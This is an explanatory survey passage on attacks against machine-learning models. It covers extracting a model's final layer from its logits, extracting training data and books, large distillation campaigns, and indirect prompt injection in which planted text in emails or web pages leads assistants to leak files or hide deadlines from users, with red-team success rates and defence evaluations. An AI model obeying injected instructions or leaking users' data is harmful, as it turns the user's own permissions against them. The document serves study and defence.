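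For example, suppose a model has four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. The first two logits equal the hidden numbers, the third is their sum, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. One prompt might give (3, 1, 4, 5) and another (−2, 5, 3, −9). Every other prompt then gives a weighted sum of these two lists. An observer who collects ten lists will find that only two are linearly independent, and so learns that the hidden state has two numbers.

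Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this with commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They collected the logits for more prompts than the hidden state could have entries and put them in one large table, Q. Singular value decomposition is a standard calculation that splits such a table into independent patterns and gives the strength of each:

Q = U Σ Vᵀ

The strengths are the entries of Σ. They drop sharply to almost zero after as many patterns as the hidden state has entries, which reveals its size. The product UΣ then gives the final layer itself, except that the hidden numbers may appear in a different mixture:

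UΣ = W G, for some unknown square table G

The companies' interfaces did not return all the logits. Some reported the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the chances of chosen tokens, which was enough to work out the remaining logits. For under $20, the researchers recovered the final layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that their hidden states contained 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They estimated that recovering the final layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder and more expensive.

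The attack recovered the exact parameters of one layer of a production system, which its owner meant to keep secret. The method does not extend to the layers below, and one layer is not a working copy of the model. Still, the result comes close to what Barreno and colleagues meant by a few well-chosen probes.

### From one record to whole books

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017) turned the remark about confidential training data into an attack and measured how well it worked. The attack tests whether a given record was in a model's training data, using the fact that models tend to be more confident about examples they have already seen. The attacker trains several imitation models on similar data, knowing which records went into each, and then trains a classifier to tell from a model's outputs whether a record was in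 its training data. The attacker then applies the classifier to the target model's outputs. The attack was right about 94% of the time on a model of shopping habits built with Google's service and 74% of the time on one built with Amazon's, while guessing would have been right half the time.

Membership inference works much less well on the main training data of large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that existing attacks barely beat guessing in most of their tests. These models are typically trained on each document only once or a few times, among a vast number of others, so a single document has little effect on the model.

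A language model, unlike a spam filter, can write out some of its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate hundreds of thousands of passages. They then looked for passages that GPT-2 predicted suspiciously well, for instance much better than a smaller model did. Of the 1,800 candidates they checked, 604 were word-for-word copies of training text. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. A few came from a single document, though that document usually repeated the passage many times.

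This was a tiny part of GPT-2's training data, and GPT-2 had not been tuned to act as an assistant. ChatGPT, which had been, seldom recited training data in ordinary conversation. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found an unusual kind of request that made ChatGPT stop acting as an assistant and produce raw text, as an untuned model does. It then gave out training data about 150 times as often. With $200 worth of queries, they collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, which the tuning had hidden but not removed.

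Some later models have reproduced most of a book. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They measured how much of the book each model reproduced in long, nearly exact blocks. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 77% of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 reproduced 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 96% after a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4% before it refused to continue. Few books have as many copies online as this one, so the figures are weak evidence of how much of an obscure novel or a private email could be extracted. Newer models have since replaced all four.

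The book results are also hard to classify as privacy violations, because a bestselling novel is not confidential and the person with a complaint is its copyright holder. Huang and colleagues had in mind an attacker who infers a hidden fact about someone, not one who gets a model to reproduce a published text.

### How far developers use the 2011 defence

Differential privacy now has a form that suits neural networks. In ordinary training, each example pushes the parameters in some direction. The private version limits the size of each example's push to a maximum C, adds the pushes together and then adds noise in proportion to C:

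update = (1/B) × [ Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + noise ]

where gᵢ is the push from example i and B is the number of examples in the batch. No single example can then have much effect on the finished model.

Google has used this method for the small models that suggest words on its phone keyboard. In September 2025 it released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained privately from the start, with an ε of at most 2. Google detected no memorisation in its tests, but judged that private training still produced models about as capable as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. A company competing to offer the best chatbot is unlikely to accept that loss of capability, and no developer of a leading general-purpose chatbot has publicly said that it trains its main model this way.

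VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single training sequence of 1,024 tokens. A phone number that appears in hundreds of sequences gets much weaker protection, and models memorise repeated text most readily. Private information can also reach a model after training. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a defence against memorisation does not stop a system from letting users retrieve documents they should not see, and that an agent with access to a mailbox can leak emails that were never in its training data.

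### Training a rival on a model's answers

The largest attacks of this kind do not try to recover parameters or training data. The attacker sends a model a great many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. This is called distillation. In its simplest form, the second model, or student, learns to

maximise Σ log P(answer token | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

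which is the ordinary training of a language model with another model's answers as the text. Papernot had described nearly the same procedure in 2018, but there the substitute was a tool for finding inputs that would fool the original. In distillation the substitute is the product.

Developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported campaigns of this kind. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access limits and systematically collected its models' outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed figures from that month. It reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax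 used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. In September, Anthropic (2026) published larger counts.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Accounts in the September report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July | over 3,500 at the peak |
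| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | not stated |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – | not stated |

A letter from Anthropic to US lawmakers in June had given a different figure for Alibaba, which *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports as 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. This period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two figures cannot be added. The June figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would be unremarkable for a busy customer. At the September report's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges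 a day, each account averaged more than 800.

The copiers wanted more than answers. According to Anthropic, the campaigns focused on Claude's strongest skills, such as coding and tool use, and several tried to obtain the reasoning it writes before an answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which produces the scores that another kind of training needs. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Another company sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique to extract the hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the successful techniques on a larger scale.

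Some of the copying exposed other people's data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own model's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Some contained login details and internal company code, whose owners did not know that Anthropic was receiving them.

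Someone copying a model may not have to query it themselves. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and Uren describes a grey market of resellers who supply it there for as much as 70 to 90% below the official price. They can charge so little partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from such vendors. Query limits can do little to stop someone who buys old conversations, because thousands of unconnected people have already made the queries.

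### What the companies dispute and what nobody has measured

The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Most public objections have come from others, such as Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote him calling distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology. His first point does not answer Anthropic's charge, which concerns false accounts and broken terms of service, because Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate in general.

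Both sides have a stake in the matter. Anthropic competes with these companies and has used the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It attributes the campaigns to them based on network addresses, payment patterns and other account data that outsiders cannot examine.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), have since supported the accusation in a joint advisory. They name six companies that they say copied from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and they call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. At least one part of the advisory is hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025.

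There is fairly strong evidence that large campaigns took place, since several American companies and the agencies describe the same behaviour, but much weaker evidence of how much the campaigns contributed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. A count of exchanges measures the effort put into copying, not what a company gained from it. Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the accused companies could do with their own models.

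### Why the early papers missed the rival

The Berkeley group was right that a model's answers can reveal both its parameters and its training data, and deployed systems have now leaked both. Its guess about the number of probes needed was also good for simple models. But the 2006 remarks were too brief to count as a forecast of any particular attack, and the 2011 privacy category leaves out the largest one, distillation. Huang and colleagues defined a privacy violation as compromising the secrecy or privacy of "the system's users". Distillation usually harms the model's owner, and it affects users only when whoever copies the model mishandles their conversations.

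Early researchers had little reason to consider someone copying a model to make money. SpamBayes and POPFile were free programs, and a copy of a trained filter was useful mainly for getting spam past it. A language model does work that people pay for, so a copy of its abilities can earn money without any further attack. This also explains the difference in the number of queries. Nelson and colleagues assumed that an attacker would try to make few queries, but a company training a rival model wants as many answers as it can get, because each one is a training example.

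Differential privacy hides the influence of individual training records, as Huang and colleagues said it would, for developers who accept its drawbacks. It doesn't protect against distillation, because it keeps the model as useful as possible and distillers copy that usefulness. To counter distillation, the US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that they are less useful as training data. Barreno and colleagues suggested something similar in 2006, which they called disinformation, and noticed that it reverses the usual roles because the defender misleads an attacker who is trying to learn.

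## Instructions hidden in the text a model reads

Prompt injection can work against an assistant that the attacker has never used, because the assistant reads text that other people wrote. To copy or jailbreak a language model, by contrast, an attacker has to send it requests.

Suppose an office worker asks an email assistant to summarise her new mail. One email is from a caterer, who confirms lunch for twelve on Friday and, in the last line, asks any AI assistant reading the email to end its summary by recommending the tomato soup.

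1. The assistant's software begins a prompt with its operator's instructions, which are to help with email and keep answers short.
2. It adds the worker's request for a summary.
3. It fetches the caterer's email and adds the whole text, including the last line.
4. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens and writes its answer.
5. The worker reads that the caterer has confirmed lunch for twelve and that the tomato soup is excellent.

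She didn't ask for a recommendation, and she can't tell from the summary that the caterer asked for one. This is indirect prompt injection, because a third party supplied the instruction. In direct prompt injection, the user types it.

The same steps can do real damage when the assistant has tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to send the last month of internal messages to an outside address. An assistant that can search a mailbox and send mail can follow these instructions, and the attacker can send the same email to a thousand people.

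### Why the source of an instruction gets lost

Write s for the operator's instructions, u for the user's request and e for the email. The model produces its answer y one token at a time, with probability

P(y | s, u, e) = Π P(yᵢ | s, u, e, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The caterer controls only the email e, but every factor in the product depends on e. When an assistant uses a tool, its command to send a message is also a string of tokens in y, so e affects the probability of that command too. The same parameters process every token, and the formula has no term identifying e as text from a stranger.

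Developers make injection less likely to succeed by putting markers between the parts of a prompt and training models on examples of following the operator's instructions while ignoring commands in fetched text. But the markers are tokens too, and their effect depends on what the model learned from those examples. When a model summarises an email, the email's text also has to affect the answer.

Training a model to ignore every instruction in an email would make it less useful. If the worker asks her assistant to deal with the tasks in her manager's message, she wants it to follow the instructions in that message. A coding agent installing a program needs to follow the steps in the program's documentation. Whether a sentence counts as an injection therefore depends on what the user wanted, which the user may not have stated explicitly.

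### When an attack on the learner is also the intrusion

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues distinguished an attack on a learner from an intrusion into a computer. The distinction suited their example, an intrusion detector, because someone who made the detector return the wrong label still needed another way to break into the computer it protected. With an agent, one email can do both, because an agent whose model is misled can delete files or send messages using access its user has already given it.

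The Berkeley group's detector judged events as separate points, and spam filters scored one message at a time. A spammer's message could not change how the filter treated the next one unless the filter retrained on it. An assistant may read twenty emails in a single prompt, and a sentence in one of them can change how it handles the other nineteen. The Berkeley scheme would class this as an exploratory attack because it doesn't touch the training data, but achieving the same effect on a spam filter would have required a causative attack.

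Barreno and colleagues also chose not to discuss how software turns network traffic into input for the learner. That was reasonable for a detector, but in an email assistant this is the step where the software combines a stranger's text with the operator's and the user's. Their advice on untrusted data does not carry over well to an email assistant. They recommended that, as an adversary gains more control over the data, the learner ignore data that might be tainted, but an email assistant's job is to read what strangers send.

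The victim is also different. A spam filter's operator and its users both wanted to keep spam out, so the game that Huang and colleagues described in 2011 needed only a defender and an attacker. A jailbreak sets the user against the developer. An indirect injection often harms a user who neither wrote nor saw the hostile text, and who may not be a customer of the company that trained the model.

Barreno and colleagues warned in their 2006 paper that if many sites used the same detector, an intruder could test an intrusion on a public copy and know that it would pass elsewhere. This warning closely fits prompt injection. Someone who sends an injected email usually can't see how the recipient's assistant responded, which is the same feedback problem that spammers had in 2004. But the sender can open an account with the same assistant and practise on it first.

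### Evasion or an older security flaw

There is a good case that prompt injection is only evasion under a new name. The attacker changes an input at the time of use and leaves the model alone. The attacker's problem can even be written in the same form as the evasion problems of 2004 and 2013:

maximise P(harmful action | s, u, e), by choosing e

The attacker rarely knows s or u, so e must work for many versions of both, much as a spammer's message must pass many people's filters. Methods from evasion research also work here. Programs can improve injections by trial and error, and injections written for one model often work on others.

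Unlike evasive spam, a malicious instruction to a language model doesn't have to look like something it is not. A request to forward last month's messages is legitimate when the user types it and hostile when a stranger puts it in text the model reads, even if the words are identical. A classifier that sees only the words can't tell the two apart.

Conventional computer security has dealt with this kind of confusion for decades. In SQL injection, which hackers described publicly in 1998, a website takes something a visitor has typed, such as an author's name, and inserts it into a command for its database. If the software joins the two pieces of text, a visitor can type something that ends the name early and adds a new command, which the database then runs. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the software sends the command with a blank for the name and sends the name separately,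 so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name.

Norman Hardy described a related flaw in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company that sold computer time had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to separate the permissions it used for the company from those it used for the user. Hardy proposed that users hand over the permission along with the file name, so that the compiler could write their debugging output only where they could write themselves.

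The email assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds the worker's permissions and uses them for the caterer.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), accepts the second comparison but not the first. In December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argued that developers who know SQL injection are likely to expect a similar fix. A database handles instructions and data differently, so a parameterised query can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token, and the available techniques try to impose that separation on a system that lacks it. In David C's example, an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model behind a recruitment tool to approve the application. The NCSC post calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can correct an ordinary confused deputy,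 but David C thinks they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and limit the damage.

This argument is persuasive about the model itself but weaker about the whole product, because ordinary software around the model can still block it from sending a message or opening a file.

Evasion research explains how attackers find wording that works, and why they can also get past a filter trained to recognise injections. Hardy's article explains what they gain, which is the use of somebody else's permissions. The early researchers deserve credit for the first explanation. They could also have known about the second, since they came from computer security and both Hardy's article and SQL injection were older than their papers. But a spam filter could do little more than deliver or block a message, so it had few permissions worth exploiting.

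### From a Twitter bot to an office assistant

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed publicly that text from a user could make OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon the task its developer had set. Preamble, a security company, says it had reported the flaw privately to OpenAI that May. Simon Willison, a programmer, named the problem "prompt injection" in September, after SQL injection. Twitter users soon tricked a bot that promoted remote work into posting absurd statements. Such tricks did little harm beyond embarrassing the bot's owner.

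Greshake and colleagues described the more serious version in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). They hid instructions in the text of a web page, and when a user viewed the page with Microsoft's Bing Chat open beside it, the chatbot followed the instructions and tried to find out the user's name. They also showed that injected text could spread from one assistant to another by email, or remain in an assistant's memory and affect later conversations. Few people used assistants with such tools in early 2023, so this was a forecast in the stronger sense.

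In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, it could retrieve the email along with confidential files. Copilot then followed the instructions and put confidential text into the web address of a picture in its answer. The employee's browser tried to load the picture, which sent the address, and the text in it, outside the company. Cross (2026) points out in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the theft needed no interaction from the victim. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

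EchoLeak fits both accounts of prompt injection. Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions, and the email got past it, which is evasion in the strict sense. Copilot then acted as a confused deputy by using the employee's access to fetch files for an outsider. The attack's last step is a more harmful version of the web bug, a remote image that spammers used in 2004 to learn whether someone had opened a message. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that no customers were affected.

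Four research teams published further flaws in agents within about ten days in July 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant runs any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks a button, but it did not check whether a person had made the click. Any other extension in the browser could fake a click and have the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high-severity, and critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking. Another of the four flaws involved poisoned memory, a danger that Greshake and colleagues had described three years earlier.

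The forged click differs from prompt injection, although Constantin treats the four as a single flaw. The software around the model accepted a command without checking where it came from, as Hardy's compiler did, and no text misled the model itself. Browsers already record whether a click came from a person or a script, so the forged click has an ordinary fix, while the soup email does not.

### What NIST had to add

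In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which shares its main title with the Berkeley paper of 2011. For classifiers and other predictive models, it stays close to the old categories. The attacks are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and the attacker's objectives concern availability, integrity and privacy.

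NIST has a separate scheme for attacks on generative models, which produce text or pictures. The scheme puts direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection in different classes. NIST also added an objective called misuse enablement, which means getting around the restrictions a model's owner has placed on its use, as jailbreaks do. Another addition is a capability called resource control, which an attacker has if they can alter the documents or web pages a model will read while in use.

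Classifying indirect injection requires the new capability more than the new objective. An injected email can make an assistant useless, make its summaries false or make it leak information, and the three older objectives cover all of these. The early list of harms has therefore held up better than the early list of ways to reach a model, although "privacy" now covers more than it did. In 2011 it mainly concerned what a model revealed about its training data, whereas EchoLeak exposed files that the model had just read.

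### Competitions with prizes

Much of the evidence on how often injection works comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. In one large competition, almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and got them to break their rules more than 62,000 times. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports average success rates of 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct attacks. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives only about 3.4%, so the averages must have been calculated differently, and the difference between the two kinds of attack is more informative than either figure. In a later test with a selection of the competition's attacks, the success rate approached 100% for most models within ten tries.

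The larger figure for indirect attacks suggests that developers had trained their models mainly to guard against dangerous requests from users. A model that refuses such a request in the conversation may still follow one in a file.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with $40,000 in prizes that covered only indirect attacks. An attack generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controlled the text of a marketing message and had to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would then miss the deadline without knowing anything had gone wrong.

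The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so participants did not exhaust the models' weaknesses during the competition.

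More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its rate of failure was weak (−0.31) and could easily have arisen by chance. Dziemian and colleagues think how a company trains its models matters more.

Attacks also transferred, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, while none of the attacks collected against the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attack texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who can beat the strongest model can therefore beat most of the others with little extra work.

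These participants could see the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. But they had only one turn, so they could not adapt an attack as the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

### System cards in 2026

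Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards, and some now report how the success rate of prompt injection changes with the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had had the same independent chance, 200 attempts would have succeeded almost every time, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. In a coding test, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

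In October, OpenAI reported figures for GPT-6 Sol, which Cross gives as 99.99% robustness against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The model therefore failed more often against indirect attacks (2.87%) than against direct ones (0.01%), the same pattern as in the 2025 competition. OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests, so their figures don't show whose models are safer.

Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark that Gray Swan, the company behind Dziemian and colleagues' competition, built from 1,804 attacks. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

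That benchmark uses attacks written for other models. Anthropic also ran tests in which the attacker could prepare for the scenarios or refine injections against Claude models. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. The extra safeguards inspect text before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also check the agent's actions.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
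|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacking program | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, newer attacking program | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

In the test with the newer program, every successful attack was on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate classifier, meant to stop misuse in cybersecurity, had sent about 64% of the requests to that model instead of Fable 5.1. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 may therefore be much more robust than the table suggests, but a customer uses the whole system, including the older model.

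The two coding rows also show how much a result depends on the attacker. The contrast is sharper for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic tested on the same 40 scenarios with the same number of attempts. The older program succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, while the newer one, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. The success rate on the public benchmark also rose after Gray Swan added newer attacks. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% success rate for Opus 5 after fifteen attempts. By September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model, though part of that rise may come from other changes to the test.

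Low success rates per attempt also understate the risk, because most failed attempts come from searching for a text that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models the attacks had originally worked against, at least half succeeded again. The share would probably be lower in real inboxes, which vary more than a fixed test scenario. Still, an attacker can fail hundreds of times on a private account, where no victim sees the failures, and then send only the email that worked.

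## Defences that were proposed and how they held up

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues followed their classification of attacks with a short list of possible defences. They called this part of their work speculative and left it to later research to find out whether any of it would help. The list contained five ideas:

- Regularisation penalises complicated models during training, so that a few planted examples can't bend the model far.
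- Randomisation varies the position of the decision boundary. An attacker who wants to move it past one particular input then can't tell how much work that will take.
- Information hiding keeps the training data, the features or the state of the model from the attacker.
- Disinformation gives the attacker false signals. A defender might let people believe that a certain intrusion goes unnoticed, then watch for anyone who tries it.
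- Detection looks for signs of the attack. A defender can test each newly trained model on known intrusions, because a sudden rise in misses suggests tampering. Clusters of inputs close to the decision boundary suggest that somebody is probing it.

Regularisation adds a term to the ordinary training objective:

minimise Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ J(f)

Regularisation, a proposed defence against poisoned training data, trains a model f to minimise its loss plus a penalty, λJ(f). The loss is high when f gets training examples wrong, J measures how complicated f is, and λ sets how much that matters. If J is the sum of the squared weights, it is 16 for a filter with a weight of 4 on one word and 8 for a filter with a weight of 2 on each of two words. To change the model much, a poisoned example has to outweigh both the penalty and the honest data. But the penalty also reduces the influence of honest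 examples, so the model adapts less well to them.

The other ideas have drawbacks too. Randomisation makes the model less accurate when nobody is attacking. Barreno and colleagues compared detecting probes to detecting port scans, in which an intruder tries a computer's network entry points one after another. Port scan detection had already become an arms race, and they did not know whether systems that keep retraining could avoid one.

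### Cleaning the training data

By 2011 the Berkeley researchers had tried out two defences against poisoning, which Huang and colleagues describe. One of them, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), checks whether a new message makes a spam filter worse:

1. Train a filter on a base set of messages.
2. Add the new message and train a second filter.
3. Test both filters on a quiz set of messages with known labels.
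4. If the second filter makes substantially more mistakes, discard the new message permanently.

RONI rejected every message from the dictionary attacks on SpamBayes, because the attack messages did so much more damage than ordinary ones that they were easy to pick out. It also affected the filter's accuracy on ordinary mail. When a filter was trained on 1,000 messages, screening them with RONI first raised the share of spam it classified correctly from 80% to 87%, but lowered the share of legitimate mail it classified correctly from 98% to 95%. Most people would rather delete some spam themselves than lose legitimate mail.

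Testing a model reveals only damage that affects the test examples. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a defence that discarded training emails if they made a spam filter less accurate on a set of test emails, missed most messages from the focused attack, which aimed at a single future email that was not in that set. A backdoor in a language model is similarly hard to find because the people who write the test questions don't know the trigger.

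RONI would be too expensive for developers of large language models anyway, because it trains a new model for every candidate example, and Rando and colleagues note that a single training run can cost millions of dollars. Developers instead screen documents by features such as source and quality, without measuring how each one affects the model. Filtering can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute describes early evidence that this works, but says it is unclear how precisely it can be done.

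The other defence, ANTIDOTE, repaired the detector on the Abilene network that attackers could poison with irregular extra traffic. The original detector looked for the patterns in which traffic varied most, and it measured variation by the variance, which squares each value's distance from the average. One extreme value can dominate a variance. ANTIDOTE used the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead:

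MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|

If the traffic on a link is 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 units in five periods, the variance is 2 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1. If an attacker raises the last value to 100, the variance rises to about 1,254, while the MAD is still 1. ANTIDOTE also set its alarm threshold using a method less sensitive to extreme values. Huang and colleagues reported that ANTIDOTE substantially reduced the effect of outliers and could reject poisoned data.

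Robust statistical methods work when most of the data haven't been tampered with. But they protect an estimate of what is typical, and a backdoor can work without changing that estimate.

### Evasion without a proven defence

The outlook was worse for defences against attacks on a model already in use. In 2011 Huang and colleagues wrote that "no proven defense against evasion has thus far been proposed". They saw promise in giving misleading answers to an attacker's probes and in randomising classifiers. In one experiment they cite, Biggio and colleagues combined many spam filters trained on random subsets of the data or features. The combination did no better than a single filter in normal use but was significantly more robust under attack. Nobody had shown that randomisation generally forces an attacker to make more queries.

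Some defences for language models randomly alter the prompt before the model reads it. Randomness helps less in a chatbot, because the user can see that an attempt failed and try again. A prompt that such a defence stops nine times out of ten will probably get through within ten attempts.

Detection is probably the 2006 idea that has carried over best. AI companies look for accounts that send suspicious requests and ban them. Some defences still use information hiding by running a secret check on the model, and US agencies recommend a form of disinformation, in which companies give altered answers to anyone they suspect of distilling a model. Regularisation is now a routine part of training, mostly for reasons unrelated to security.

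Adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it to respond correctly, was not on the list. Its nearest early relative is the filter with which Dalvi and colleagues anticipated disguised spam. For images, the standard version solves

minimise over f: Σ max loss(f(xᵢ + r), yᵢ)

where the maximum covers every change r within a set limit. At each step a program finds the most damaging allowed change to a picture, and training then adjusts the network to classify the changed picture correctly. This makes the network more robust, but only against the kind of change it has practised on. For language models, nobody has a natural limit for r or a reliable program for finding the worst prompt. Developers therefore train mostly on attacks that someone has already found.

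Many developers also protect a language model by using classifiers to screen its prompts and answers. Early researchers studied similar filters mainly as targets of attack. Layering imperfect defences is an idea from ordinary security engineering.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

A defence can look strong because it was poorly tested. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a defence for an image classifier that had appeared at a leading security conference. The classifier got 92% of ordinary test pictures right. When Carlini ran the attack that came with the published code, accuracy rose, even though following the gradient was supposed to lower it. He changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

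Carlini's change is a very simple adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. By 2025, researchers who worked on images had largely accepted that defences need to be tested against adaptive attacks, but people who proposed defences for language models usually tested them on a fixed set of old attacks or with a general attack program not adjusted to the defence. Barreno and colleagues had warned in 2006 against judging a learning method by one type of attack.

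*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with stronger attacks. In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed texts, scored how close each one came to success, and used the best to improve its next proposals. Some attacks used gradients, some trained a language model to write better attacks, and some had a language model rewrite the most promising texts. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

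| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders, markers or other protective text in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| A secret check that the attacker should not know about | 2 | 76% for one, or 95% if the attacker knew its design; the other failed in every case |

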